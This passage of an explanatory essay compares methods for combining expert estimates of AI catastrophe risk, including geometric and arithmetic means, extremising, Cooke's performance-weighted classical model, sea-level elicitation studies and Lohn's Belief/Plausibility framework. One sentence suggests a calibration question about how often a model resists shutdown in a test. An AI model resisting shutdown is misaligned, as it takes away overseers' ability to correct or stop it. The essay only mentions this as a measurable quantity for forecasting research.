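Because the camps are the same size, the median is halfway between them, but it jumps to one camp's figure if a single person switches sides. The arithmetic mean is steadier, but the skeptics have almost no influence on it. If all 11 of them lowered their estimates from 0.12% to one in a million, the arithmetic mean would stay at about 10%, while the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%.

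The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because one very low estimate can pull it down a long way. Claire, a skeptic in the 2023 project, put the risk at one in a billion. If one of the 11 skeptics gave the same estimate, the geometric mean would drop from 1.7% to 0.9%. A single answer of zero would make the result zero. Analysts avoid this by replacing zeros with a small positive number, but the result then depends on the number they choose.

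Which mean to use depends on what one thinks the estimates represent. Someone who thinks each camp has an even chance of being right should put the risk at 10%, the arithmetic mean. Someone who sees the estimates as noisy readings of the same evidence has more reason to average the log-odds.

The geometric mean also gives the same answer whether the panel updates on new evidence before or after combining its estimates. Suppose everyone learns of a result that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The geometric mean is then 4.9% in either order, while the arithmetic mean gives 21.6% if the panel updates first and 25.1% if it combines first.

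### Extremising

Suppose two people start at 50%, see different and independent evidence, and each end up at 70%. Any average of their estimates is 70%, but the two pieces of evidence together justify 84%. Extremising corrects for this by pushing the combined figure further from 50%. One way is to multiply its log-odds by a number $a$ greater than 1:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

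Extremising with $a = 2$ turns an average of 70% into 84% and an average of 10% into 1.2%, because it moves estimates away from 50%. If people would have said 1% before looking at any evidence, then the evidence has already raised their estimate to 10%, and doubling the distance from 1% in log-odds gives 55%. The result therefore depends on the base rate, which nobody knows for AI catastrophe. The 2023 participants had also spent eight weeks sharing their evidence, so extremising had less unshared evidence to correct for.

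Extremising has a good record on ordinary questions. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared 21 rules on three data sets. One contained judgements about whether 25 social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The other two came from the geopolitical forecasting tournament in which the Melbourne group tested IDEA. Many of the rules gave extra weight to estimates from people who showed signs of care or knowledge, such as narrow intervals, long comments or a good quiz score.

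An extremised arithmetic mean did best overall, while the plain mean and the median were often among the worst. But the differences were small. On the social-science findings, Brier scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.15 across the rules, and on the other two sets the best and worst rules were 0.01 to 0.02 apart. Hanea and colleagues also tuned the amount of extremising on questions whose answers they already knew. They explain that extremising helps when the average is usually on the right side of 50%, as it was at least 84% of the time in their data, and does badly otherwise.

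The version of the rule used for the social-science findings would turn an average of 70% into 94%. It would turn the 10% from the two camps into about 0.01%, a tenth of the skeptics' own estimate. Nobody has proposed using that setting for AI risk, but a rule's success on one kind of question is a poor reason to trust it on another.

### Two peaks behind one number

A mean of 10% could come from 22 people who all say 10%, or from a panel on which nobody is anywhere near it. A government should treat these cases differently. If the panel is divided, research into which camp understands AI better might be worth paying for, whereas a unanimous panel has no rival views to test. If the results fitted the concerned camp's view four times as well as the skeptics', weighting the divided panel's camps four to one would raise the mean to 16%. The opposite result would lower it to 4%.

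Averaging can also produce an answer that everyone rejects. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert who is 90% sure that a quantity is between 0 and 1, and another who is 90% sure it is between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their intervals gives 5 to 6, which both think very unlikely. Averaging their full probability distributions instead keeps both peaks. This doesn't work for a yes-or-no event such as an AI catastrophe, because averaging two probabilities leaves a single probability, which doesn't show that the experts disagreed.

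### Cooke's classical model

Organisers can give more weight to experts who have shown good judgement. Roger Cooke's classical model does this with calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know but the experts do not. Experts usually answer 10 to 15 of these alongside the panel's main questions. For each quantity, an expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which divide the possible answers into four ranges.

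Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the true values in the lowest range, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Write these expected shares as $q_k$ and the actual shares over $N$ questions as $s_k$. The calibration score is

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{q_k}\right),$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. $C$ is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. Suppose an expert's 90% intervals contain the truth on eight questions out of ten, with one miss on each side and the rest split evenly around the median. That expert scores 0.83. Someone whose intervals contain it on only four of the ten, again with the misses and hits split evenly, scores about 0.002.

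The information score, $I$, measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a flat one. An expert's weight is proportional to

$$C \times I,$$

or zero if $C$ falls below a cutoff. Calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands within a panel, while information scores differ much less, so calibration dominates the weights. Often one or two experts get nearly all of the weight.

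*Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) points out that even an expert whose best guess was exactly right on nine questions out of ten could fail the calibration test. True values that equal the expert's median all count towards the same range, so that range would contain far too many of them.

### How often performance weights win

Hemming and colleagues applied the classical model to the Great Barrier Reef estimates. Only 23 of the 58 participants reached the usual minimum calibration score of 0.05. The table gives the median group's score, and the last column uses the best-performing versions of the weights.

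| | Averaging interval ends | Averaging distributions, equal weights | Averaging distributions, performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Information | 1.51 | 1.14 | 1.56–1.68 |
| Combined score | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.50–0.60 |

Performance weights made the groups' answers more precise without changing their calibration. The improvement was modest, and the researchers tested the weights on the same 13 questions they had used to set them. Some weighted groups' best guesses were also less accurate than the median individual's. Hemming and colleagues say that improvement is not guaranteed in any particular case.

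A fairer test sets the weights on some calibration questions and scores them on others. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 professional studies, training the weights on 80% of the questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of them. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, including those 33, and performance weights won in 42 (86%). If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 42 wins would be less than one in a million.

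Performance weights scored better on the combined measure because they gave much narrower distributions that were nearly as well calibrated. On calibration alone, equal weights did slightly better on the unseen questions, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. Someone who mainly wants to avoid being surprised by a disaster may therefore be better off with equal weights.

Earlier tests that left out one question at a time had mixed results. In one, performance weights did better in only nine of 14 studies, which is weak evidence in their favor. Colson and Cooke argue that this kind of test is biased against performance weights, because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who got it wrong. The objection is sound, although Cooke isn't a neutral judge because he invented the weighting method.

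Cooke's team also tested whether some experts are better calibrated than others or just luckier. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. If luck explained everything, the real panel's average calibration would beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This is strong evidence that experts differ in skill, at least across questions in the same field.

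The weights may matter less than the rest of the classical model. Averaging everyone's best guess, the usual shortcut, gave errors 1.46 times as large as taking the median of the experts' combined distribution with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as with performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for their full uncertainty and combining it properly. For example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to the true number, 200.

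### Ice sheets and sea level

Of the environmental problems to which performance weights have been applied, the melting of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets is perhaps the closest parallel to AI catastrophe. The stakes are large, the horizon is 2100 or later, and physical models are unreliable. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall published a first study in 2013. Critics objected that they had said too little about how strongly the experts disagreed, and proposed a "consensus distribution" to account for the disagreement.

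Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied that the proposal was just an unusual way of averaging the experts' percentiles, a method that had failed the calibration test in 18 of 33 panels. On the separate complaint about disagreement, they wrote that "two schools of thought" with ranges that don't overlap may point to an ambiguity in the question or a difference in what the experts know, and would normally send the organisers back to the experts. They had found no such split. The AI-risk camps are split in this way, and eight weeks of going back to them in 2023 barely helped.

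According to the University of Bristol, an international team asked 22 experts for plausible ranges of sea-level rise from melting ice under low and high warming for a later study, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). After adding other sources of sea-level rise, the researchers estimated a 5% chance of more than two metres and advised planners to consider such a rise within this century. For a city building a sea wall, these unlikely high outcomes matter more than the average. The researchers also estimated a 5% chance that, with 5 °C of warming, the ice sheets alone would add more than 7.5 metres by 2200.

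But the weights in that study were unstable. Cooke and his co-authors recalculated them for 20 experts using every possible set of 13 of the 16 calibration questions. Only eight experts ever received any weight, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 1. The researchers conclude that their tests support performance weighting as a method but don't confirm any particular set of weights.

### What could serve as calibration questions for AI catastrophe

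*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) says the best calibration questions are predictions in the same field as the main question. Past facts from that field or predictions from a neighbouring one are acceptable, and past facts from a neighbouring field are a last resort. In one study, a parasite had begun to infect a new host species of oyster and no data existed on that pairing, so the organisers asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the newly infected one.

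For AI catastrophe, organisers could ask how many serious AI incidents companies will report next year, or how often a given model will resist shutdown in a specified test. They could also draw questions from neighbouring fields, such as how often laboratory workers have infected themselves with dangerous pathogens, or how long governments took to regulate earlier hazards. Questions about governments might be especially relevant, because much of the dispute is about whether people would respond in time.

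All of these are about quantities, whereas a forecast of catastrophe is a probability. Hanea and Nane want calibration questions to have exactly the same format as the main question, but Hanea and colleagues note that scoring people on probabilities takes far more questions than scoring them on quantities. Scoring them on probabilities around 0.1% would take thousands of questions.

There is still a reasonable case for using such scores, because experts differ persistently in calibration. Someone whose 90% intervals usually miss the true value should probably count for less than someone whose intervals usually contain it. In the geopolitical tournament, Hanea and colleagues put the previous year's best forecasters in a separate group, which outperformed the others each year, though not by a statistically significant margin. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the result then depends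 on who is invited. With 16 skeptics and six concerned members instead of 11 of each, the arithmetic mean falls from 10% to 5.5%.

The case against is that the tasks are so different that skill at one may not transfer to another. Hanea and Nane see no reason to believe it does, and they cite two studies in which people who were good at judging single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. In the 2025 check of XPT forecasts, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with estimates of risk by 2100. The choice of questions could also determine which group scores better, since XPT's experts did better than its superforecasters on AI progress and worse on climate technology.

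Near-term scores could justify giving less weight to badly calibrated people in both camps, but they are a weak reason for choosing one camp over the other. The classical model would be risky here because it concentrates weight on so few people. In the recalculations for the ice-sheet study, one person repeatedly ended up with all the weight. If that happened here, the panel's answer would be about 20% or about 0.12%, depending on that person's camp.

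### Ranges, camps and imprecise probabilities

Organisers can decline to give a single figure instead of trying to improve it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that a probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die with only three faces seen so far, one with a star and two blank. The probability of rolling a star is 1/3 based on the visible faces, but only one of the six faces definitely has a star, and up to four might have one. Lohn calls the 1/6 the Belief in a star, which is the strength of the evidence for it, and the 4/6 its Plausibility, which is what remains after removing the evidence against it.

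An expert on AI risk would divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen ($C$ in Lohn's notation), certainty that it won't ($N$) and ignorance ($I$). Then

$$\text{Belief} = C, \qquad \text{Plausibility} = C + I, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{C}{C+N}.$$

Lohn uses this to show that two camps could be 250-fold apart in probability and still have the same Belief.

| | $C$ | $N$ | $I$ | Probability | Plausibility |
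|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

A mediator would want to know that these two people agree about the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much is unknown. The numbers are invented, though, and Lohn thinks the real camps probably do have different Beliefs, judging by their stated reasons. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. Those questions would be easy to add to any of the three protocols.

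Combining the answers is harder. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If they assign the rest of their confidence to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a Belief of 3% and another gives 4.2%. For two people at 20% and 0.12% who also claim no ignorance, the second rule gives 0.03%, which is lower than either estimate, because it treats the two as independent evidence. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn suggests a rule that is equivalent to the geometric mean of odds when nobody claims any ignorance, which leads back to 1.7% for this pair. He acknowledges that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming.

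Imprecise figures are also hard to check and act on. Someone who gives a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of 99.85% has ruled out almost nothing, so events could hardly prove them wrong. A government that acted on Plausibility would treat almost any poorly understood technology as an emergency, while one that acted on Belief would ignore dangers with no precedent. Lohn replies that his main aim is to describe risk better, not to measure it more accurately. He adds that large Plausibility figures might prompt stronger policy, but that will appeal mostly to people who already want it.

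Sea-level researchers have had a similar argument. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* notes that experts' judgements about events nobody has observed are difficult to check against known data. It cites Le Cozannet and colleagues, who argue that what experts know about future sea levels is compatible with too many different probability distributions, and prefer methods that go beyond probability. Cooke's group takes the opposite view and thinks analysts should be able to explain why they express uncertainty as subjective probability instead of "imprecision".

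A simpler alternative is to publish the spread. Quartiles suit this better than the full range, which is too sensitive to one extreme person. The two-camp panel's quartiles, 0.12% and 20%, show the split clearly. Organisers can also report each camp's estimate separately, with the camp's size and main reasons. But readers can then pick the figure they like, and dividing people into camps may exaggerate a split that came partly from recruitment, as it did in 2023.

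A report can give each camp's estimates separately and still include a combined figure. Hanea and colleagues recommend keeping individual opinions alongside any aggregate, which also lets readers see how the combination rule affected the result. As a further safeguard, the classical model has experts and organisers commit to the method of combination before they know what it will produce. This is harder to arrange for AI risk because everyone already knows roughly what each camp will say and can work out that the arithmetic mean favours the concerned and the geometric mean favours the skeptics.
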